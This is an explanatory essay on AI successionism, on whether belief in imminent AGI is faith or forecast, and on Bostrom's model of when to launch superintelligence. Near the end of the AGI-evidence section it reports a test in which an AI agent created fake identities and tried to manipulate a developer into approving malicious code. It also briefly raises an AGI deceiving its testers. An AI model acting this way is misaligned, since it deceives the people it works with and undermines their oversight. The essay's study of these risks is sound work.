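"No affinity" means indifference, which is different from wanting people gone, though it could still be dangerous in someone deciding how much care to take. But sympathy with the movement is poor evidence of successionism, since many people like it because they want faster progress and less regulation. When Altman told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me", he was boasting about speed.

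### What did Larry Page say to Elon Musk?

Larry Page, who was running Google when it bought DeepMind, is the most powerful person linked to successionism. Most of the evidence is about an argument in which he reportedly called Musk a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species.

Two detailed accounts give different dates for this, though both place it at a birthday party for Musk in Napa Valley. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, writing for TIME in *The control key* (2023), dates it to 2013, while *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) dates it to 2015. In Isaacson's version, the argument helps to explain why Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. In the other, Google already owns DeepMind, and the argument comes a few weeks before the dinner that led to OpenAI. The two men often argued about AI, so Page may have used the word more than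 once.

Metz and colleagues have better evidence than Isaacson. They interviewed two people who were at the party, though they don't say whether those two heard the insult. They also report that the party had more than 30 guests and that some gathered to listen. Isaacson probably relied heavily on Musk, who discussed the disagreement with him, according to Fortune (2023).

The view Page was defending is less clear. Metz and colleagues report that he expected people to merge with machines, after which many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. In Isaacson's account, he asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would just be the next stage of evolution. Critics usually quote a line about digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution, but the wording may not be Page's. According to Slashdot's excerpts, it comes from Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life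 3.0*, in which Tegmark was describing Page's argument.

Musk told the story again under oath in April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he said Page had replied that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". This is the only one of these accounts in which Page plainly accepts replacement.

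The testimony carries some weight because lying under oath is a crime. But Musk was recalling a conversation from about eleven years earlier, and the story helped his case. He was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding mission, and *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he told the jury OpenAI existed because Page had called him a speciesist. *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (Axios, 2026) called the story "oft-told".

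The trial added a more damning quotation but no new witness to the argument. Musk also testified that Page stopped speaking to him after Musk hired Ilya Sutskever away from Google, which is a more ordinary reason for the end of the friendship. Page very probably did call Musk a speciesist, but only Musk says that Page was content for humanity to die out, and none of these accounts gives Page's own version.

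### Are minds what matter?

Page's insult, "speciesist", draws on the best argument for succession. Philosophers popularized the word "speciesism" when they argued that an animal's pain matters as much as the same pain in a person. Successionists apply this reasoning to machines. If a machine could have experiences like ours, it is hard to see why they would matter less because the machine is made of silicon. Machines might also have richer experiences than ours, and live in far greater numbers and in places where people can't. A universe full of them could then contain much more of what matters than one with only people in it.

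Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asks why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame further. Sutton prefers to compare AIs to children. He asked Price whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Every generation gives way to one with strange new values, and few people consider that a catastrophe.

This is a good argument for treating conscious machines well, but it doesn't justify replacing people with them, because people would still matter even if machine minds mattered just as much. A successionist must also argue that people and machines can't both flourish, or that people would be in the way. Sutton's remark about holding the universe back is a claim of this kind, but he stated it conditionally.

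The argument also assumes that the successors would be conscious, but nobody knows whether they would be. If they were not, consciousness would end with humanity even if the machines carried on. Even conscious successors might not care about anything worthwhile. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously, though he accepts much of the successionists' premise. Truthdig quotes him as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if it were the only way, and a reliable one, to create godlike minds that cared about each other and had fun. He added that people don't face this choice now. In another interview, he said that he didn't mind a better organism replacing him but feared that it "won't be better".

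Torres counts Yudkowsky among the supporters of human extinction because of such remarks. Ozy Brennan, a writer from the same community, told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". Brennan seems closer to the truth, since Yudkowsky is campaigning to stop anyone from building an AI that could replace humanity.

Existing people have also not agreed to any of this. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin, in a passage excerpted in *Can Humanity Survive AI*, that Page and Sutton wanted to play "dice with humanity's future", which he thought should be a crime. Sutton himself gives consent some weight. He told Patel that change should be voluntary and not "imposed on people". That is hard to reconcile with his view that succession is inevitable, since it would then be imposed on anyone who objects. He also pointed out that most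 people already have no say over nuclear weapons, but that is not a good reason to give them no say over this too.

A more intelligent mind isn't necessarily a better one. Yudkowsky imagined a highly intelligent AI that filled the universe with smiley faces. Patel made the same point about people, arguing that if we expected future humans to be Nazis, we would not happily hand them power just because they were our descendants. Faggella sometimes appeals to sentience instead, and has written that whatever has the most of it should be "running the show". But a capacity for feeling doesn't confer a right to rule. A surgeon should still be the one to operate, even though a patient in agony feels much more.

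### How common is the view?

There seems to be no survey of whether AI researchers would accept AI replacing humanity, which leaves only journalists' impressions as evidence. Surveys in the field more often cover how likely researchers think AI is to cause human extinction, and a researcher who answers "ten per cent" could be appalled by the prospect or willing to accept it.

The most detailed accounts come from Sigal Samuel, who attended another of Faggella's symposiums, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), she reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her that it would be all right if humans did not survive. He said the human spirit would live on in AIs because they had learned from human writing. This is unusually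 direct evidence that someone inside a large company accepts replacement, but Samuel had agreed to name only the keynote speakers, so we don't know who he is or what he works on.

Samuel concludes that this is "not a fringe view", but people who accept an invitation to discuss a worthy successor are a poor sample of AI researchers. Not all of them were successionists, either, as some wanted only to merge with machines. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree. If Faggella was right, successionism is rare.

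In an interview quoted by Truthdig, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, said that "a lot of" the people he talked to believed it would be good to wipe out humanity. He described a lunch in Palo Alto where young AI scientists said they would never have a "bio baby", because parents become committed to their human child when they should be committed to the AI of the future. However, he later told Price that the believers were few but held very influential positions.

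The journalist Jasmine Sun gathers her evidence at AI parties and conferences and in off-the-record interviews, according to Qureshi. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* reports that she found a "smaller group" with "successionist-lite" views, meaning that they don't mind, or would even prefer, AIs running things. This view fits AIs inheriting control from humanity at least as well as it fits AIs replacing humanity, so her group may include people who would be horrified by human extinction.

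Selection could make these reports understate or overstate how common the view is. Researchers whose employers promise to benefit humanity may keep quiet about not minding its end, and journalists may be more likely to remember a researcher who admits it. Lanier's point about influence is easier to check because the most influential people in AI often speak in public. None of the current heads of the largest AI companies is known to have said that human extinction would be acceptable. Page comes closest, if Musk's testimony is accurate, but he stopped running Google's parent company in 2019.

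## Is belief in imminent AGI a faith or a forecast?

Sutton and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people should welcome machines that could replace humanity, but both assume that somebody will be able to build them. Many developers go further and expect AGI within about ten years. They treat this as a forecast, much like one about the price of solar panels, but several critics think it is the central doctrine of a new faith.

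### The case for faith

Émile Torres, a former believer, makes the broadest charge, that a "secular religion" is driving the race to build AGI. After leaving the evangelical Christianity of their childhood, Torres took up transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the body and lifespan through technology. They have said it filled "a religion-shaped hole". According to Religion News Service, they now consider themself an "ardent apostate".

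Torres finds a Christian counterpart for most of what the movement promises. Believers hope to escape death, live where nobody suffers, and build "a heaven in the literal heavens" by settling space. Anyone who dies too early can have their body frozen and hope for resurrection. Torres likens the singularity to the Rapture and an AI catastrophe to the last judgment.

An obvious objection to calling this a religion is that its supposed members can't stand one another. After the attack on Altman's house in April 2026, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance quickly, blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" and posted a photograph of Charles Manson. Torres calls this a family dispute, because they think people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up share the goal of a civilisation spread across many galaxies, and disagree mainly about whether society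 is ready for superintelligence. A single religion can contain such disputes. Christians have argued for centuries over whether Christ will return before or after the thousand years of peace.

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain, likens the two camps to "sects or denominations" and adds that "they really want to convert us all". He also finds a doctrine of damnation in Roko's basilisk, which he calls "AI hell". He thinks people evolved religious patterns to cope with lives that are short and largely outside their control. Epstein interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who runs a health supplement company and doesn't build AI. Cannon said that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity were "the same thing" in his mind.

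The Catholic Church objects on different grounds. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note approved by Pope Francis, says that "substituting God for an artifact of human making is idolatry". It warns that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Psalms, which have mouths but do not speak, because AI at least appears to speak. It adds that people who deify AI are really worshipping humanity and become enslaved to their own work. In his first encyclical the following year, Pope Leo XIV compared an AI future that excludes God to the Tower of Babel, according to Today's Catholic's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026).

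The idolatry charge is about whether people owe a machine worship, so no forecast can refute it. If a superintelligence arrived tomorrow and cured cancer, the Church would still forbid anyone to worship it. The charge plainly fits Levandowski's church, but it fits Altman less well because he denies that his company's models feel divine.

### What a resemblance can show

Even if Torres is right about every parallel, and Geraci is right that Jewish and Christian apocalypses shaped the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil, AGI could still be five years away. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Lemaître was largely right, and the evidence that persuaded most astronomers had nothing to do with his priesthood. It was the discovery in the 1960s of radiation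 left over from the early universe.

A belief's ancestry can still reasonably affect how far we trust the people who hold it. In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy thinks the long record of failed prophecies should make people discount experts' warnings of disaster to some degree, because people find such stories attractive and may believe them too easily. This is a much stronger reason to discount a researcher's hunch that the end is near than to discount a measurement, because a test score doesn't change with the hopes of the person reading it.

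Forecasts of real catastrophes can also sound apocalyptic. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing nuclear power as "moonshine", a remark that *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) cites in discussing AGI. A prediction that year that one bomb would destroy a city within twelve years would have sounded like religious prophecy. Levy's own example is climate change, where scientists predict flooded cities and mass displacement on good evidence. The Vatican seems to accept this point about AI. The officials who condemned idolatry also wrote that the danger AI might pose to humanity's survival "demands serious attention", although they considered its misuse by malicious people more pressing.

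Ozy Brennan, the writer from Yudkowsky's community, objects that Torres lumps together people who don't share a doctrine. Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many advocates of AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to let people live as "immortal superbeings" in a structure built around the sun from the asteroid belt. If Brennan is right about Andreessen, he likes AI but is closer to an unbeliever than to a member of a rival sect. Brennan does concede some overlap between the camps, and jokingly compares their hostility to that between different kinds of Lutherans.

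Seth Lazar thinks Torres's framework ignores much of AI's history and calls it "highly polemical". He blames the shortage of serious scholarly engagement with it on Torres and Timnit Gebru, who he says use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replies that the framework is new and that more people are using it. Neither point does much to show whether the framework is accurate, since angry critics can still be right about the developers. Developers whose belief in AGI meets a religious need may also be right about AI.

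Torres has a good case that some AGI developers get from AGI what others get from religion. Brennan has been to parties where half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity extinct, and people don't usually behave this way about technologies such as solar panels. But Torres's framework is so broad that hope, fear, haste and delay all count as signs of the same faith, so it is hard to say what a secular belief in powerful AI would look like.

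### Dates and revisions

One way to tell whether belief in imminent AGI is a faith or a forecast is to look at how people hold it. Someone making a forecast should be willing to give a date, say what evidence would change it, and revise it when the evidence changes.

A specific date is little evidence that a belief in imminent AGI is a forecast rather than a faith. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, which was more precise than any prediction Altman or Amodei has made about AGI. She said the prophecy came from aliens through automatic writing. How people arrive at a date is better evidence. If forecasters choose dates early enough for AGI to save their own lives, they are probably hoping rather than predicting.

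In 2007 an editor of Wired proposed that AI experts tend to predict human-level AI for near the end of their own lives, and named this tendency the Maes-Garreau law. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the law on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had assembled. Of these, 95 gave a timeline, and for 55 of those the forecaster's date of death could be estimated. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, placed human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The law did not hold, since about 17 per cent would have fallen in that window if the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each death.

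This rules out only one kind of wishful thinking among the forecasters. A person who hopes that AGI will save them needs it to arrive before they die, but it could arrive thirty years before. A better test would be whether older forecasters predict earlier dates than younger ones do.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that about a third of what they took to be expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, which fits O'Sullivan's complaint about dates too distant to check. They mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how each prediction was reached, not who made it. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec all appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and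 Security* (2025) still repeated the original finding. The result about lifetimes does not depend on that column.

Armstrong sorted the predictions again and found that 54 per cent of those by researchers working specifically on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. People who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it, which may explain the difference, though critics could also take it as a sign of faith among the AGI researchers.

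All these predictions are now old, and forecasts have since changed. In the 2010s the median AI researcher expected AGI in the second half of this century, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, and a growing number of researchers and industry leaders later gave much earlier dates. The revisions went in the direction enthusiasts wanted, which is a reason for some suspicion, but they also followed a large improvement in what AI could do, which is a good reason to revise a forecast.

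Levy proposes two signs that people really believe a story of doom: they care about the quality of their evidence, and they make personal sacrifices to act on the belief. In an Ipsos poll from May 2012, eight per cent of people named that December as the date of the apocalypse, but few seem to have taken out large loans on the assumption that they would never have to repay them. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, gave up a job at Anthropic. Such sacrifices show that a belief is sincere, but only the quality of the evidence can make it a forecast. Martin's most important follower lost his job too. Levy thought it was probably too early to judge the AI experts who predict extinction.

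Sceptics should have to pass the same tests. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that it may be impossible, and that if possible it is still "many, many key technical innovations away". He may be right, but he gave no date and named no result that would change his mind, so his position is no easier to check than that of the people he accuses of "summoning a digital God".

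### When a prophecy fails

Critics who see AGI as a faith often expect believers to keep believing whatever happens. That expectation owes a lot to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described Martin's group, which they and their paid observers had joined by pretending to believe. Martin had predicted a flood and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it. Neither came. According to the book, the group had made little effort to win converts until then, but now explained the failure away and began to seek them eagerly. The book helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people who have given up a great deal for a belief will defend it against contrary evidence.

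*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) argues from newly unsealed files in Festinger's archive that the book's central story is false. Martin and her followers had been seeking converts for months before the prophecy failed. They sent announcements to more than fifty editors and publishers, planned a book, and pressed their message on visiting teenagers. After the failure, Martin recanted and the group dissolved.

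The psychologists also caused some of the behaviour they had come to observe. Martin's followers treated Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry, as spiritually important. On the night the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Charles Laughead, the doctor who had lost his job, went after him. Riecken said his own faith was weak and asked for help, and Laughead gave a speech in reply, saying, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote a new message explaining that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

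Kelly's evidence for this interference is strong because it comes largely from the researchers' own notes, but his claim that the researchers knew their account was false is harder to prove. Martin's followers did defend the belief for a few days, taking the new message to the press and singing carols on Christmas Eve in the hope that the aliens were merely late. But later studies tend to support Kelly's view that failed prophecies damage groups. A Pentecostal group did not rush to convert others after its apocalypse failed to arrive, a Baha'i group shrank and lost conviction, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after predicted dates passed. The Witnesses survived, however, and now number in the millions.

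The history of AI looks more like Kelly's account than Festinger's. Most of the failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database date from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when funding and enthusiasm declined. Researchers did not respond by insisting that AGI had been imminent all along, and by the 2010s most were predicting that it was far off. If AGI fails to arrive by the early 2030s, the most likely result is that many people will lose interest.

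Some may instead decide that AGI has already arrived. Martin's followers could all see that there was no flood, but AGI has no agreed definition, so a company could declare that its latest model qualifies. Jehovah's Witnesses had expected great events in 1914, and later taught that Christ had begun to rule invisibly that year. Altman's announcement that we are in the singularity is a little like this, since daily life was going on much as before. However, an AI model's abilities can be tested, while Christ's invisible rule cannot.

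### The evidence in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that skilled people have also done. A model's "time horizon" is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours, though the later figure came from a new and harder set of tasks. If time horizons kept doubling at that rate, models would handle tasks that take a person a working year, or roughly 2,000 hours, by the autumn of 2028.

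That is a forecast, since anyone can check it in two years and it could easily fail. Models also do worse where success is hard to define. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but they cannot quickly check whether a new research direction was a wise choice.

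In the autumn, AI developers achieved major results in mathematics, where answers can be checked. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs.

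The forecasters who were most wrong about this had underestimated progress. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, had given a 10 per cent chance that a person or an AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem when nobody could predict its solution date, and suggested that its age made an early proof unlikely.

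Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named "in advance" as the warning sign of dangerous AI. If so, he would pass the hardest test for a forecast. But the best-known earlier link between the hypothesis and dangerous AI is a 2014 thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into a computer to do it. Bostrom was illustrating how an AI could pursue a harmless goal by terrible means, not proposing a test of how close danger was. People who believe in a warning sign should also worry less while it is absent, and Yudkowsky was not noticeably calmer before November. Williams suggests, more modestly, that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

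The singularity depends on whether AI speeds up the making of better AI, and Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether it does. In October the lab reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. He may have meant gains made after the October report, or he may have used a looser standard in an interview than his colleagues used in the report. The report deserves more weight because it contains measurements.

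Anthropic's case points the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's recent progress was roughly twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed most of the increase to AI. METR is independent and had unusual access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

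People and organizations in the field have published evidence and doubts that could weaken the case for imminent AGI, which would be unlikely if the belief were a religion. Google DeepMind published a finding that made the intelligence explosion look less close, and METR published the tasks that the models it tested failed. Mowshowitz, a commentator who thinks AI may well kill everyone, wrote that METR's assessment had led many people to expect AGI sooner, and listed ways the estimate could be wrong.

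### Insiders and outsiders

Staff at AI companies expect more from AI than other people do. In surveys that Anthropic ran in August 2026 and published in October as *The AI expectations gap*, 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mostly about the future.

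That April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of outside experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

The two surveys asked about very different things, so their results need not reflect a clash between believers and sober outsiders. Making one great discovery is far easier than outperforming nearly all lawyers, architects and accountants at their jobs, and a person could consistently expect the first by 2030 and the second in 2050. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely an achievement of that rank. If it counts, the forecast by Anthropic's staff came true about three months after they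 made it.

Neither group is an ideal source of forecasts. Anthropic's employees chose to work there, spend their days with people who agree with them, and stand to gain if they are right. They do, however, see unreleased models before anyone else. The outside panel has less reason to hope for AGI, but it answered before the mathematics results of the summer and autumn, and superforecasters have just underestimated AI in the one area where the outcome is known. The panel's dates should probably be earlier, though not necessarily as early as Anthropic's.

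### Nearness, power and salvation

The belief that AGI is near is a forecast. Its holders give dates and revise them, and they cite public measurements that critics can dispute. It is a much better forecast than it was in 1965 or 1993, but current models are weak at tasks that need judgment, so AGI could well arrive later than predicted. The evidence doesn't justify certainty either that AGI will arrive by 2030 or that it is decades away.

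The belief in AI's enormous power is partly a forecast. Models already surpass nearly everyone at proving theorems, and METR's evidence suggests that they may be speeding up their own development. The further claim that AI will become a mind that can do almost anything depends on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic. This somewhat supports Good's idea, but the evidence covers one company for about a year, and is little help in estimating how quickly such a mind could build factories or test medicines on people.

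The promise that AGI will cure diseases can be checked one disease at a time, and Amodei admitted that his version of it might be wrong. There is no comparable evidence for the promise that AGI will end death and scarcity for good. A 27-hour time horizon is not evidence that a person would survive being uploaded, or that whoever controls the machines will share what they produce. People confident of that outcome are relying on something much closer to faith.

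No one would survive to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction, so the warnings have to rest on smaller failures that people can observe. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that an Anthropic agent had created fake identities during a test and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to Axios. No known harm resulted, and the test was unusually permissive. Such incidents make Hubinger's estimate of more than ten per cent reasonable to debate, but they can't support Yudkowsky's claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, which depends on a long argument about machines that don't yet exist.

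## When does the promise of very long life justify a risk of extinction?

Someone who has no religious feelings about AI and simply wants to go on living could still conclude that humanity should take an enormous risk to build it. Yudkowsky made a rough version of this argument in 2000, when he wrote that delay would condemn people then alive to die of old age. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked it out in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). This was a surprise because he had become known for warning that superintelligence could destroy humanity, and he still thinks it could.

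Bostrom starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation, but will die before long without it. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI often use, because a healthy person can decline to play Russian roulette and carry on living.

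The paper takes a person-affecting view, in which a choice is judged only by its effects on people who already exist. An impersonal view also takes into account all the other lives the choice makes possible, including those of people not yet conceived. Bostrom left that view for later work and also set aside theology, digital minds and other matters he calls "arcane".

### From 40 years to 1,400

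Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today has about 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Roughly 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, and if that rate never rose with age, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Suppose that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately with probability x and otherwise succeeds. It then raises life expectancy if

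(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

The chance of success, 1 − x, must therefore be more than 40/1,400, or about 3 per cent, so x must be below about 97 per cent. At that threshold, a person would be swapping 40 expected years for a 3 per cent chance of 1,400, which has the same average. Bostrom claims only that any risk below the threshold would increase life expectancy. He does not claim that people should accept the swap, and many would refuse it.

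The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the chance afterwards, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. If the yearly chance of dying stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that chance, so launching is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

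If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect to live another 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, it would rise to 67 per cent.

The threshold also falls if people care less about distant years. Bostrom's medium discount rate is 3 per cent a year, at which a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as this year. He applies discounting to the question of when to launch, but his formula also works for the choice between launching now and never. The following calculation is not his. A life with a yearly risk of death m is worth 1/(m + 0.03) discounted years, which is 1/0.055, or 18.2, without superintelligence and 1/0.0307, or 32.6, with it. The threshold is then 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44 per cent.

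If superintelligence abolished death, a life would be worth 1/0.03, or 33.3 discounted years, and the threshold would be 45 per cent. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, living forever justifies only about one percentage point more risk than living for 1,400 years.

People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. To allow for this, he borrows a curve from health economics, in which the value of a life rises with its length raised to the power of 0.74. The curve bends only slightly, so without discounting it lowers the 97 per cent threshold only to about 93 per cent. It also implies that someone with 40 years left would accept up to a 40 per cent chance of immediate death in return for a chance of 80 years. That seems far more risk than most people would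 take, and the researchers who estimated the curve presumably did not ask about lives of 1,400 years.

### When to operate

A patient can also postpone an operation in the hope that surgeons will get better at it. Bostrom's timing model adds this option. In the model, about 2.5 per cent of people die during each year of waiting, but researchers also have more time to make the launch safer.

Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent and that research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting one more year lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. The 2.5 per cent of people who die in that year lose their 50 per cent chance of a very long life, a loss of about 1.25 points, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to about 20 per cent, the gain and the loss from waiting another year are both about 2 points, so it is time to launch.

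The exact formula for the best delay, in years, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it. If the expression inside the logarithm is one or less, the best delay is zero. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and no discounting, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
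|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch, the first because the work is soon done and the second because people would die waiting for almost no reduction in risk. In the slowest case, launching today maximises life expectancy despite a 50% chance of killing everyone.

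A bigger reward hardly changes these answers. If success abolished death instead of giving people 1,400 years of life, the risk at which it is best to launch in the 10 per cent case would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. Bostrom shows that this holds even if life after superintelligence is infinitely good. With his medium discount rate and research that cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, launching immediately is best only if the risk is below about 34 per cent.

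The timing model differs from Pascal's wager, in which the infinite reward of heaven outweighs anything a person could stake on it. If the launch is delayed a year, most people will still be alive to claim the reward, with better odds. A larger reward makes dying while waiting and losing everything in a failed launch equally worse, so its size has little effect on the choice between launching and waiting.

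Gan (2026), an economist, points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the rate at which safety research reduces the risk matters much more, and that nobody has measured it. Gan considers a regulator who caps the monthly risk of catastrophe. Under a cap, weak research is a reason to wait longer, whereas in Bostrom's model very weak research is a reason to stop waiting. In Gan's main scenario, developing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If research is productive enough, a lab could reduce this to 8 per cent by putting all its computing power into safety before resuming development, without delaying any milestone by more than a year. These figures rest on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so they only illustrate what a delay might achieve.

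### Swift to harbour

Bostrom doubts that safety research will progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its forerunners. Afterwards, they can test the real system and use it to help with their work. He therefore assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year, moderate progress for several years, and very slow progress after that.

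On these assumptions, the best plan is usually to pause for months or a few years once AGI exists but before deploying it fully. Bostrom also finds that reaching AGI sooner is often worthwhile, because more people would still be alive when the productive period begins. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where AGI would normally take five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

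The advice depends heavily on the burst of progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than derives. Researchers will plausibly learn more from a real AGI than from its forerunners, but a dangerous AGI might be able to deceive the people testing it, which could make the months after its arrival less productive than he expects.

The advice to pause is also harder to follow than the advice to reach AGI quickly, which companies already want to do. They would have to hold back just when their product became most valuable, and Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer's advantage is probably only a few months. A company that rushed to AGI and then skipped the pause would take a greater risk than is optimal under the model.

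Bostrom also considers a version in which developers run safety tests during the pause. They should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. This improves the expected outcome, but only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch after a bad result.

### Who consents to the operation?

Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy, since nobody controls the date of superintelligence and attempts to delay it could go wrong. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push development towards less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He also says no single date is best for everyone. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, his formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should want to launch in about four months, while someone with sixty years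 left should want to wait nearly thirteen years.

He thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But the comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a heart patient decides whether to risk his own life, while whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. This doesn't affect its calculation, which concerns how long people would live, but even someone who accepts every number in the paper can deny that a company has any right to act on it.

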